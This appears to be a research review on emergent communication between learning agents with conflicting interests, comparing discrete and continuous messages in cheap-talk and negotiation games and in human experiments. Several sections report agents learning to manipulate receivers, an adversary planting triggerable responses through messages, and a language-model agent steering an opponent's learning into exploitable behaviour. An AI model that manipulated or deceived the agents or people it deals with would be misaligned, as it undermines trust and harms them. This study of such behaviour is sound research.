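The idea that this experiment favours symbols comes from an earlier draft of the work, *Selfish Emergent Communication*. The draft presented it as a separate finding that discrete protocols were better suited than continuous ones to learning cooperative communication.

Noukhovitch and colleagues are much more cautious in the published paper. They still report the comparison, but they say they are not arguing that discrete messages are superior, and they note that some of the discrete runs were manipulative too. The abstract lists three lessons for other researchers: communication increases with cooperation, communication should be distinguished from manipulation, and both agents in a negotiation game must benefit for communication to emerge. None of these lessons concerns the choice between discrete and continuous channels.

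Some discrete runs were manipulative, so a finite vocabulary does not make exploitation impossible. This would be expected, because with 64 symbols or more, an accurate code gives the receiver all the precision it needs to reach its own target. Any protection has to come from the agents failing to learn such a code or from the sender abandoning it. The results still support the weaker claim that, under this training procedure, symbols led to manipulation less readily than real numbers did. The claim that discreteness prevents manipulation comes from the draft, and the published paper is not evidence for it.

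No other group appears to have published a replication of the comparison, although the code is public and includes the settings for both kinds of sender. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, also study both kinds of message, but on cooperative tasks, where neither agent gains by exploiting the other. They add a bias to the learning process to help good codes emerge with continuous messages. If continuous senders need this help even when the agents share a goal, a continuous sender's poor result in a competitive game may reflect how it was trained more than the kind of message it sends.

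## Why the continuous sender lost: capacity, noise and training

In an appendix to the published paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the continuous sender with one change. The sender drew its messages from a bell curve, and it now learned the logarithm of the curve's variance instead of the variance itself. The messages were still real numbers and the two agents still had the same conflicting targets, but the agents now shared the losses fairly equally, even at b = 120°, and far fewer runs were manipulative.

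Most of the apparent difference between symbols and real numbers therefore came from how the sender represented its own noise. Noukhovitch and colleagues attributed the earlier result to optimisation difficulties.

As with symbols, an even split at 120° may only mean that the agents hardly communicate. The rerun is therefore good evidence that a sender using real numbers can avoid being exploited, but weaker evidence that the agents shared much information to their mutual benefit.

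### Could a limited vocabulary have protected the sender?

Even the smallest vocabulary in the experiment, with 64 symbols, would let the receiver come within 1.4° of its own target on average. The discrete channel therefore had enough capacity for the receiver to exploit the sender almost fully, which counts against the simplest explanation for the original result, that symbols carry too little information for the receiver to exploit.

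Much smaller vocabularies would not have helped either. If the sender uses n symbols evenly, the receiver's average error is a quarter of the arc that each symbol covers, or 90°/n. With four symbols, the receiver misses its own target by 22.5° on average, but at b = 120° the sender still loses 120°, because the receiver's errors are towards the sender's target as often as away from it. With two symbols, the receiver loses 45° and the sender 115°, which is 25° worse than silence, so a single bit is enough for manipulation. Only a one-symbol vocabulary, which is equivalent to having no channel, guarantees the sender's safety.

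A subtler version of the explanation is that discrete senders leave much of their capacity unused. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, found something like this among agents with a shared goal. The sender saw an eight-bit number, and the receiver saw some of the bits and had to recover the whole number. With 1,024 symbols available, the sender could have transmitted all eight bits every time, but in successful runs it sent little more than the bits the receiver lacked. The more closely training approximated truly discrete messages, the less surplus information the sender transmitted.

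But these senders left out only what the receiver had no use for. On the circle, the receiver can use every detail of the sender's target, so the same tendency would not lead the sender to withhold anything. Even when the receiver could already see the whole number and needed nothing from the sender, the messages still carried considerable information about it. The receiver had been ignoring these messages, since it did just as well when Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled them.

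### Learning a variance and learning its logarithm

REINFORCE multiplies each payoff, measured against the running average, by the gradient of the log probability of the message. For a message m drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, the log density is

log p(m) = −½ log(2πv) − (m − μ)²/(2v).

Differentiating with respect to v gives the gradient that the original sender followed:

∂ log p/∂v = ((m − μ)² − v)/(2v²).

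If a message unusually far from the mean earns a high reward, this is positive and the curve widens. If a message close to the mean earns a high reward, the curve narrows.

Now let the sender learn ℓ = log v instead. Since v = e^ℓ, a small change in ℓ changes v by v times as much, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by v:

∂ log p/∂ℓ = ((m − μ)²/v − 1)/2.

*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for the log standard deviation, log σ, which is twice as large because log v = 2 log σ.

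The two gradients agree when v is 1 but differ a hundredfold when v is 0.01:

| Where the message lands | Variance v | Gradient for v | Gradient for log v |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two standard deviations away | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| At the mean | 0.01 | −50 | −0.5 |
| Two standard deviations away | 0.01 | 150 | 1.5 |

Suppose the rule adjusts v directly, with a step size of 0.001, and a message earns one unit more than average. If v is 0.01 and the message was at the mean, the rule subtracts 0.05 and leaves an impossible variance of −0.04. If the message was two standard deviations from the mean, v rises to 0.16, sixteen times its previous value. A sender that learns log v would multiply its variance by 0.9995 in the first case and by 1.0015 in the second.

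Setting a floor on the variance prevents negative values but does not stop the upward jumps. When the variance is 100, by contrast, a message two standard deviations from the mean gives a gradient of only 0.015, so the same payoff changes v by 0.000015. The original sender's noise level therefore changed erratically when its messages were precise and barely changed when they were vague.

Very precise senders also have trouble learning their means. The gradient for the mean is (m − μ)/v, whose typical size is 1 when v is 1 and 10 when v is 0.01. Zhang, Li and Li (2019), in *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, showed that this can make learning fail even with a single agent. Their learner received a random number, chose an action a and received a penalty of a², so it only had to learn to choose zero. They trained it with PPO, a widely used relative of REINFORCE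 that limits the size of each update. Its behaviour oscillated and diverged as its choices became nearly deterministic.

Zhang and colleagues tried three common ways to stabilise training. Rewarding the learner for staying random worked but led to a worse final result. Setting a minimum variance allowed a better result, but training was still unstable. Tighter limits on each update only delayed the instability.

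Learning the logarithm of the standard deviation σ does not solve this second problem. Han and Yang analysed single agents that control simple physical systems and learn log σ. As σ shrinks, the noise in the whole gradient estimate relative to the true gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ². In their one-step case, the updates to log σ stay moderate in size, but the true gradient they should follow shrinks towards zero. The rerun on the circle could therefore have stabilised the sender's control of its variance directly, but its control of the mean only indirectly, by making very small variances easier to avoid.

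### Why a sender needs control of its noise

Once the receiver has learned to reach its own target at b = 120°, the sender's quickest response is to become less informative. It can move its means together until every target produces much the same message, or leave them where they are and widen its bell curve until messages for different targets overlap.

A little extra noise does not help, though. Suppose the noise spreads the receiver's choices in a bell curve around its own target. With a standard deviation of 20°, the receiver loses 16° on average and the sender still loses 120°. The sender's loss falls to 118° at a standard deviation of 40°, 111° at 60° and 101° at 90°. The sender has to add a lot of noise before its payoff improves noticeably, so a learning rule that follows payoffs gets almost no guidance at the start.

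A sender that learns log v can cross this flat stretch in small steps and then respond once its payoff starts to improve. The original sender could hardly do this because, while its variance was small, a single lucky or unlucky message could undo many earlier adjustments. A fair division requires even finer control, because the sender has to stay informative enough to benefit from the receiver's response while the receiver keeps adjusting.

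This account is an inference from the formulas, which explain why the sender had poor control but not why poor control should have favoured the receiver. An erratic update could also make a sender vague, and its variance would then barely change, which would protect the sender.

### Learning speed

The continuous sender may have lost partly because the receiver, with its better learning signal, adapted faster. This is also an inference, since Noukhovitch and colleagues did not compare different learning signals for the receiver.

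A rough model shows how much learning speed could matter. Suppose the receiver's choice lies between the two targets, and each agent's learning pulls it towards that agent's own target. Because the loss is the angle itself, the pull does not weaken as the choice gets closer, so the faster learner would pull it all the way. If the loss were the square of the angle, each agent's pull would weaken as the choice neared its target. With a receiver that learned twice as fast as the sender, the choice would then settle two-thirds of the way from the sender's target to the receiver's. At b = 120°, it would be 80° from the sender's target and 40° from the receiver's.

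Kharitonov and colleagues also tested training with an exact gradient for the receiver and sampled messages for the sender. In the number game, this method succeeded in more than half of runs, compared with about a fifth when both agents learned by REINFORCE. The two methods used different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the exact gradient.

The receiver had this advantage with both symbols and real numbers, so the advantage alone cannot explain why the two channels gave different results. It might explain why the sender was usually the victim once something else had weakened its learning.

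Noukhovitch and colleagues drew a separate learning rate for each agent, so some of the 100 combinations would have given the sender a higher rate than the receiver. A search for the combination with the lowest sum of squared losses is likely to pick one in which the agents' learning speeds happen to balance. A channel's best result may therefore be weak evidence of which agent would win under ordinary settings.

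### Smoothness

Real numbers may also make it easier for the receiver to keep up with changes in the sender's code. If the sender shifts its whole code slightly, so that a message that meant 40° now means 50° and one that meant 41° now means 51°, what the receiver learns from one message also corrects its responses to nearby numbers. With 64 unrelated symbols, the receiver has to correct its response to each symbol largely separately, and each symbol appears only once in 64 messages on average. A sender using discrete symbols would then benefit from a new code for longer.

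This is an inference too, and the difference may be smaller than it sounds. A neural network that receives symbols still processes all of them with the same later layers, so it could learn to rotate all its responses by the same amount without relearning each symbol. Smoothness could also help the sender, because the sender can discover what a slightly different message does without leaving the code the receiver understands.

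The rerun counts against smoothness as the main cause. Most of the manipulation disappeared when senders learned log v, even though they still sent real numbers to a receiver that could generalise between them. At most, smoothness could explain any remaining difference or make a badly controlled sender easier to exploit.

### Learners that anticipate each other

If the trouble lies in how two learners adapt to each other, one remedy is a sender that anticipates the receiver's next adjustment. The earlier draft of the circular-game study used such a method, LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner improves its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two agents. A LOLA learner instead improves

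V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

its payoff after the other agent has taken one more learning step, Δθ₂. Since that step depends on θ₁, the learner can choose its own behaviour partly for what it will teach the other agent. On the circle, such a sender could take into account that a precise message today will help the receiver find its own target tomorrow.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without messages. Each agent loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and its partner loses 3. Two ordinary learners lost 1.99 each. When one used LOLA, it lost 1.28 and its ordinary partner lost 1.54. Two LOLA learners lost 1.04 each.

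Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner", but the naive learner also did better with LOLA than it would have with another naive learner. The LOLA agent got a larger share of the joint improvement. If cooperation offered less to gain, the same foresight could do more harm.

LOLA's assumptions give its user a privileged position. In its basic form, the learner knows the other agent's weights, although Foerster and colleagues also let it estimate them from behaviour. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each LOLA agent expects to shape its opponent without being shaped in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces failures to the same mistake, with each agent pressing ahead because it assumes the other will give way. If only the sender on the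 circle used LOLA, the outcome might not be fairer, since the advantage could pass from the receiver to the sender.

An agent can also influence another's learning without seeing its weights. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that could only add messages to what a learner observed. It could not hide the rest of the observation, change the rewards or see the learner's actions, but it could still slow the learner down, help it, or plant responses during training that let the adversary control it afterwards. The harmful messages worked by interfering with how the learner learned, whereas a learner that has finished training can ignore useless messages.

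*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar effect through game moves alone. One language model updated itself only after its opponent had updated several times, so it was rewarded for steering the opponent's learning. It led ordinary learners into exploitable behaviour in three competitive games, but improved the joint result in two cooperative ones. Each move was a single token, so a small, discrete set of actions did not prevent exploitation by an agent trained to steer its opponent's learning.

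### Symbols that are continuous during training

Some agents that send symbols after training learn with something closer to real numbers. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the chosen symbol with a list of weights that add up to 1. Kharitonov and colleagues give the weight of symbol i as

yᵢ = exp[(gᵢ + log pᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(gⱼ + log pⱼ)/τ],

where pᵢ is the symbol's probability, gᵢ a random number and τ a temperature. Take two symbols with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and suppose the two random numbers happen to be equal. At a temperature of 1, the receiver gets a blend with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.1, the weights are about 0.9998 and 0.0002, which is almost a pure symbol.

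A self-interested sender trained on its own loss through such blends would have the unfair advantage of gradient-passing, even though its messages would be discrete after training. Kharitonov and colleagues' agents shared a goal, so their experiments do not show how strong this effect would be if the agents' goals conflicted.

### A controlled test

An experiment to isolate the effect of discreteness would start with a continuous sender that learns log v in the circular game, then vary one feature at a time.

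| Feature | What to change | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | Give the sender 2, 4, 16, 64 or 256 symbols | If smaller vocabularies protect the sender by more than the geometry predicts, size affects learning as well as capacity |
| Order among symbols | Round real-valued messages to 64 levels, then repeat with the levels shuffled into a fixed random order | If the receiver takes more with ordered levels, smoothness favours it |
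| Noise | Hold the variance at several fixed values, and replace a fixed share of symbols at random | If manipulation appears only when the sender learns its own variance, the cause is poor control of noise |
| Learning speeds | Vary the ratio of the two learning rates, and train the receiver by REINFORCE as well | If the winner changes with the ratio, speed matters more than the channel |
| Gradient-passing | Let the sender's loss pass back through the receiver in both channels, using Gumbel-Softmax for symbols | If the sender now wins in both, access matters more than discreteness |

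In the order test, rounding a real number to 64 levels makes the channel finite but leaves neighbouring messages close together. Shuffling the levels then removes this closeness without changing the number of messages or the quantities the sender learns.

Matching the noise is harder, because noise drawn from a bell curve usually changes a message only slightly, while random replacement can turn it into any other message. The experimenter could choose the two noise levels so that a receiver with full knowledge of the code would make the same average error on either channel. The experimenter would also need to search equally thoroughly for good settings for both channels, and compare each agent's loss with 90° in every run.

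## Other experiments with neural agents: negotiation, mixed motives and shared goals

Outside the circular game, experiments with neural agents have mostly varied either the conflict of interest or the kind of message, but not both. Those that vary the conflict show how one agent comes to exploit another, but they don't test whether a different kind of message would have prevented it. In the experiments that do compare kinds of message, the agents share a goal, so neither would gain by exploiting the other.

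### Negotiation over items

In the negotiation game, two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has private values for the items, from 0 to 10 points per item. Agent A goes first and the two alternate. On each turn, an agent proposes a division or ends the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

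In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao and colleagues turned two communication channels on and off in this game. One showed each agent the other's proposals. The other carried non-binding messages of up to six symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of eleven symbols that had no meaning at first. When the proposal channel was off, proposals still determined the division, but an agent who accepted one did so without seeing it.

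Both channels are discrete, and a proposal can take at most 6³ = 216 values, far fewer than a string can. The important difference is that the game's rules define what a proposal means and make it binding once the other agent accepts.

Self-interested agents that saw each other's proposals each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to them, by keeping the items they valued most and giving up others. With symbols alone, one agent took everything, and which agent did so kept changing during training. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. A classifier correctly predicted an agent's values from the messages 21 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent from a blank transcript.

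Self-interested pairs earned 75 per cent of the highest possible joint reward with symbols alone, 77 per cent with no channel and 87 per cent with both channels. As on the circle, total reward barely reflects how one-sided an outcome is. A pair in which one agent always took everything would still earn about 73 per cent, close to the first two figures, because an agent values the average item at 5 points and the higher of two agents' values averages 6.8 (5/6.8 ≈ 0.73).

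These figures come from games with a random limit of four to ten turns. When the limit was always ten, self-interested pairs earned 74 per cent with symbols and 23 per cent with no channel. The symbols may have helped them reach a deal in time, but 74 per cent is again roughly what they would earn if one agent took everything.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent with ten partners, some of which cared equally about both agents' rewards. When the agents could communicate only through symbols, the self-interested agent got 97 to 100 per cent of what the pool was worth to it against these generous partners. When the agents saw only each other's proposals and it could not tell its partners apart, it got 76 to 88 per cent. The experiment did not include a test without a channel, so the symbols may not have caused the more lopsided result, but they clearly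 did not prevent it.

### Why the dominant agent stayed silent

Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiments with self-interested agents. Without a channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was agent A instead of agent B. They consider A the more plausible winner because it moves first, as in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. When the agents saw each other's proposals, the split was nearly even, with A slightly ahead.

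When the agents could communicate only through symbols, agent A remained as dominant as it had been without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues spent several weeks trying to reproduce the original study's roughly equal average rewards, with help from its researchers, but could not.

To check whether the agents were simply struggling to invent a code, the researchers replaced the symbols with something much easier to learn. For each of the three kinds of item, an agent now chose whether to reveal that part of its proposal, so it could disclose everything by choosing "reveal" three times. Agent B revealed information, while agent A learned to hide everything and still took nearly all the items. A benefited from hiding its proposals because it had to share the items once its proposals became visible.

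This is good evidence that A benefits from silence and can learn to maintain it, but weaker evidence about why the symbols failed. Two agents have to discover a symbolic code together, and they may fail even when both would benefit from one.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then replaced the rule for ending the game, under which B had too easily learned to accept whatever A proposed. Under the new rule, the game ended only when an agent matched the other's last proposal. That is hard to do without seeing the other's proposals, so both agents now did badly without a channel. With symbols, both earned more, although their rewards fluctuated and the total remained low.

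The vocabulary and learning settings were the same under both rules. When the agents could exchange symbols, A kept its advantage under the first rule and both agents did better under the second, so a discrete channel neither creates nor removes the advantage an agent has without communication. A designer who wants fair negotiation should therefore look first at what each agent would get without communicating.

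### Continuous messages and the option of silence

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, gave agents a continuous channel that they could turn off. At each step, a gate trained by REINFORCE determines whether an agent shares a vector of real numbers that describes its internal state. Each agent receives an average of the vectors that the others share.

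In one test, predators with limited vision searched a grid for a prey that could not move. The prey earned 0.05 points per step until a predator found it, so revealing its position would reduce its reward. It learned to keep its communication gate closed in every version of the game. Predators communicated almost constantly when they gained reward from others reaching the prey. When they lost reward from this, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey themselves.

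Noukhovitch and colleagues object to treating Singh and colleagues' predator-prey experiments as communication under partial conflict. Predators and prey shared network weights, so the opponents did not learn independently. Singh and colleagues state that communication brought no gain or loss in the version described as mixed, so the agents had no conflict over it. The competitive version, whose main result was silence, combined a stage in which the predators benefited from searching together with a later one in which they were rivals.

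These objections are sound, and the experiment shows that the shared weights mattered. When the predators were cooperating, their constant communication pushed the shared weights towards communicating, so the prey took longer to stop.

To stop communicating, the prey only had to learn to close a gate, whereas the sender in the circular game had to change its output for every possible target. An explicit option to send nothing might therefore protect a sender better than a restricted vocabulary would, though neither study compared the two.

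### Continuous messages that mislead

The prey protected itself by withholding information. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) studied a sender that could gain by giving its teammates false information. The agents moved around a grid, either to cover as much of it as possible or to reach assigned goals. Each agent converted what it saw into a vector of real numbers and sent that vector to its neighbours.

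Training had two stages. In the first, the whole team learned to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, while the others' weights stayed fixed. Its learning rule followed the gradient

gₙ = E[Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ],

where Aₙ is how much better than expected the self-interested agent did and πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability of agent j's action given what all the agents observed. As in REINFORCE, the gradient concerns the learner's own weights, but the sum includes its teammates' actions as well as its own. Since their actions depend on its messages, the gradient shows how to change those messages so that teammates more often do what benefits the sender. This is the access to other agents that Noukhovitch and colleagues ruled out on the circle.

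Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent learned to manipulate its teammates and did significantly better than the cooperative team. It received no reward for harming the others, but it ignored their rewards while competing with them for limited resources. To examine the messages, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from the vector it sent.

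The design strongly favored this sender because its teammates had learned to trust messages from an agent that shared their goal, they could not adjust when its goal changed, and the gradient passed through their networks. They were like Rayco when he keeps believing Sally after her pay changes. If the teammates had continued to learn, they could at least have learned to ignore the messages, so this stage of the experiment does not show that the harm would last. It also does not show that using real numbers caused the harm, since Gumbel-Softmax would have given a sender of symbols a similar gradient through the teammates' networks.

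A sender can also exploit responses that a receiver learned before communication began. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025), the receivers could already classify what they saw, and the senders communicated by drawing. When the agents' interests conflicted, senders learned to draw convincing copies of real things seen in the environment, and receivers became harder to fool. When the agents began to cooperate after 300 rounds of training, the drawings gradually became abstract symbols.

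This suggests a protection that the argument from small exaggerations does not cover. A receiver has no prior response to symbol 17, so a sender cannot deceive it by forging something familiar and must first establish a meaning for the symbol. But this protection would come from the symbol not resembling anything, rather than from its being discrete, because a finite set of pictures could still contain convincing forgeries.

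### A sender trained to persuade

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a sender to influence a receiver while giving the receiver a reason to keep listening. In their simplest test, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets nothing if it hires nobody. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. Each letter is a single symbol, 0 or 1.

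If the letters carry no information about the students, the employer hires nobody, because its expected payoff from hiring a student would be -1/3. Cheap talk cannot improve on this in equilibrium, because for every student the professor would use whichever symbol led to more hiring.

To avoid this outcome, Lin and colleagues added what economists call obedience constraints, which require that the receiver gain from following the sender's advice. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share q of the weak ones. The employer does at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it if

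1/3 − (2/3)q ≥ 0, or q ≤ 1/2.

The professor's best permitted rule is therefore to recommend half the weak students. The training program penalised the professor's network for breaking the constraint.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with training on the professor's reward alone and with the older method in which the receiver's error trains the sender. The table gives the payoffs per student that each outcome implies.

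| How the professor's network learned | Outcome | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own reward | Uninformative letters | 0 | 0 |
| From the employer's error | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| From its own reward, with obedience constraints | All strong and half the weak students recommended | 2/3 | 0 |

With the same two symbols, the result was babbling, an equal division or a one-sided outcome, depending on how the sender learned. As with the firm that recommends projects to investors, the constraints keep the sender from manipulating the receiver but let it take the entire benefit.

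A stricter constraint can make the payoffs to the professor and the employer more equal. If the employer had to gain at least 1/6 per student, the professor could recommend only a quarter of the weak students and would earn 1/2. When Lin and colleagues required a larger gain for the employer and penalised violations more heavily, the letters became more honest.

The constraints do not require an altruistic sender, since the professor earns 2/3 with them and nothing without them. But the training program needs the receiver's behaviour and an estimate of its payoffs. Lin and colleagues suggest training the sender with a simulated receiver and then using it with other rational, self-interested receivers. However, they point out that an employer that thinks ahead could refuse to hire anyone for a while to force the professor to be more honest.

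They also argue that there should be more possible messages than actions to recommend. If each message stands for one action, the receiver can only follow the advice or ignore it, and a few bad recommendations during training may lead it to stop following them. Their constraints therefore allow continuous messages as well. However, the professor's network succeeded with two symbols for two actions, so this test does not show that a larger set is necessary.

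### What discreteness changes when goals are shared

Rounding real-valued messages to a few levels barely reduces cooperative agents' performance. In *Emergent Quantized Communication*, by Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2023), a sender described a target, which a receiver had to pick out from a set of candidates. In one game, the targets came from 10,000 objects with four attributes. The sender's network produced a vector and rounded each entry to the nearest of a fixed number of levels. With 100 entries and ten levels, the rounded messages worked about as well as unrounded ones, whether the targets were objects, images or customers' questions to a bank.

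Two levels per entry were almost enough, provided the message had about 50 entries. Even with two levels, 50 entries allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different messages.

Symbols trained with Gumbel-Softmax did much worse. A single symbol from a vocabulary of at most 100 could not distinguish 10,000 objects. But strings of symbols also did badly, even with a million possible messages. For 1,024 test images, the sender produced only 391 different strings, compared with 1,016 different messages when it used rounded vectors. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. The rounded vectors were just as discrete, but slightly different vectors remained close to one another, and gradients passed through the rounding step as if it were absent.

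Agents can also fail to use a small vocabulary that is adequate for the task. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, simulated two robot arms that had to move an object to one of four targets. Only one arm could see the target, and it could send one of four symbols at each step. When the researchers programmed it to name the target, the arms succeeded 94 per cent of the time. When it had to learn a code, they succeeded 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than the 49 per cent they achieved without messages.

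The learned code did much better, reaching 86 per cent, when the receiving arm started with the weights of one that could already interpret the programmed code. The main obstacle was therefore discovering a code rather than representing or maintaining one. The same learning method reached 98 per cent in a simpler task, in which a flying observer guided a ground vehicle, so the failure also depended on the task.

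The agents that Chauhan and Bera trained had no conflict. The near-silence between agents using symbols on the circle at 120° may therefore also be due only to their failure to find a code.

Continuous channels have their own training failures. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, had four senders each watch part of a video of two colliding balls. A receiver compared two such videos and judged which had the bouncier balls and which had the larger difference in mass between the balls. Each sender used either ten real numbers or two symbols from a vocabulary of five. Gradients passed back to the senders in both cases, so neither channel gave the senders better access to the receiver.

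Accuracy was similar, but 5 of the 20 continuous runs collapsed during training, while none of the 20 discrete runs did. If both channels were equally prone to collapse, a split this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Kaszyński trained both with the settings used for discrete messages in the rest of the study, so the continuous runs may have collapsed because those settings did not suit them. Similarly, the continuous sender on the circle did badly until it learned its variance in a different form.

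The symbols also had a clearer structure. Deleting one part of a symbolic message tended to affect the receiver's judgement of a single property, which was somewhat less true of messages made of real numbers. Symbols might therefore make it easier for an observer to tell what a sender is revealing. But discrete symbols do not always form an orderly code. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (Mihai, Weber and Franzon, 2026) compared symbols with continuous sketches for communicating numbers. Both worked well for numbers the agents had seen in training, but neither extended to new ones. The agents typically reused the symbol for the largest familiar number, or drew the same sketch for every new number.

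Agents can also develop something close to words over a continuous channel. Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) let a sender transmit any point on a plane in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*. The sender had to tell the receiver which object to choose from a set, using one of ten instructions such as "the largest" or "the darkest". After training, the points formed separate clusters that matched the instructions almost perfectly in seven of eight versions of the game.

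The receiver treated each cluster much like a word. Lan and colleagues averaged ten messages from a cluster to create a message the sender had never sent. In the version with the highest accuracy, the receiver chose the right object 63 per cent of the time from these averages and 64 per cent of the time from real messages. Guessing among the ten objects would have given 10 per cent.

In their later paper, *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues state that continuous communication prevents a discrete language from emerging. The clusters show that this is too strong if "discrete" refers to what the messages mean. Equilibrium theory also predicts discrete meanings on a continuous channel, but as a result of conflict of interest. Lan and colleagues' agents had no conflict of interest, and the clusters probably formed because there were only ten instructions to convey. On the circle, where the sender's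 target can be any angle, nothing comparable would make real-valued messages cluster.

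## Laboratory experiments with people: how the set of messages affects honesty and trust

Experiments with people have often given senders and receivers conflicting interests, unlike most comparisons of message types between neural agents. Since the 1990s, economists have paid volunteers to play cheap-talk games, and a few have varied the set of messages that senders can use.

### How the games work

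Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students in Los Angeles play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. A computer draws a state s from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and shows it to the sender, who sends one of the same five numbers. The receiver sees only that number and chooses an action a from 1 to 9. With a bias of b, they earn these points:

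receiver: 110 − 10 |s − a|¹·⁴

sender: 110 − 10 |s + b − a|¹·⁴

Both players know b and can look up the payoffs in an on-screen table. After each round, they learn the true state and the computer assigns each a new partner, so nobody can build a reputation. At the end, the experimenters convert the points into dollars.

The receiver sees each message as a sentence, such as "The number I received is 5." Because the sentence has a literal meaning before play begins, a sender can lie in the ordinary sense. The untrained agents on the circle could not lie in this sense because their symbols had no meaning.

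In theory, senders can be fully honest at a bias of 0.5, can distinguish two groups of states at 1.2 and 2, and can convey nothing at 4. Cai and Wang found that messages became less informative as the bias grew, but not as much as the theory predicts. At a bias of 4, the correlation between state and message was 0.39 and the correlation between message and action was 0.54, although the theory predicts zero for both.

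When senders sent a 5 at this bias, for example, the state was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and above 5 in only 11 per cent. A receiver who took the message literally and chose 5 would have earned about 70 points on average, while one who allowed for exaggeration and chose 3 would have earned about 80.

Economists call this pattern overcommunication because senders reveal more, and receivers rely on messages more, than equilibrium allows. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, find it throughout the experiments with one sender and one receiver, with one exception. Cai and Wang saw no sign of it fading over 31 rounds, and it persisted when they changed which messages senders could use.

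### Receivers who lost by listening

Overcommunication need not hurt anyone, since both players can gain if receivers interpret the extra information correctly. To see whether they did, one can compare Cai and Wang's average payoffs with what each player would have earned if receivers had ignored every message and chosen 5:

| Bias b | Sender, messages ignored | Sender, actual | Receiver, messages ignored | Receiver, actual |
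|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.5 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 67.2 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 60.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 36.9 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

At the three smaller biases, both players did much better than they would have without communication. At a bias of 4, senders gained 7.4 points and receivers lost 5.8. The senders therefore manipulated the receivers in the strict sense, using a vocabulary of five numbers.

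Some of the receivers' loss may have come from ordinary mistakes. Even at a bias of 0.5, where honesty is an equilibrium, they fell 8 points short of the maximum. Some receivers were also too suspicious at a bias of 4. When they heard a 7, they subtracted the full bias and chose 3, which is far too low if the sender was honest. But random errors would have hurt senders too, so the senders' gain suggests that they pushed receivers' actions upwards.

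Blume, Lai and Lim describe an even plainer case, a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999). A seller knows whether an asset's quality is low, medium or high, and a buyer bids without knowing. In theory the buyer's suspicion prevents any trade, whether or not the seller can talk. When sellers could send one of four messages ("low", "medium", "high" or nothing), more trades took place, mainly because gullible buyers often bid more than the asset was worth.

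### Limited reasoning and reluctance to lie

Cai and Wang explain overcommunication by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes the message. A level-1 sender exaggerates just enough to get the best result from a receiver who believes the message, and a level-1 receiver corrects for that exaggeration. A level-2 sender anticipates the correction and exaggerates further. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated type that responds best to how people actually play.

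Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, show how this reasoning interacts with the size of the game. They had the same 118 students play with five states and five messages, and then with three of each. With a bias of 1, the levels predict these messages:

| Sender | Messages in states 1 to 5 | Messages in states 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Level 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 3 |
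| Level 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |

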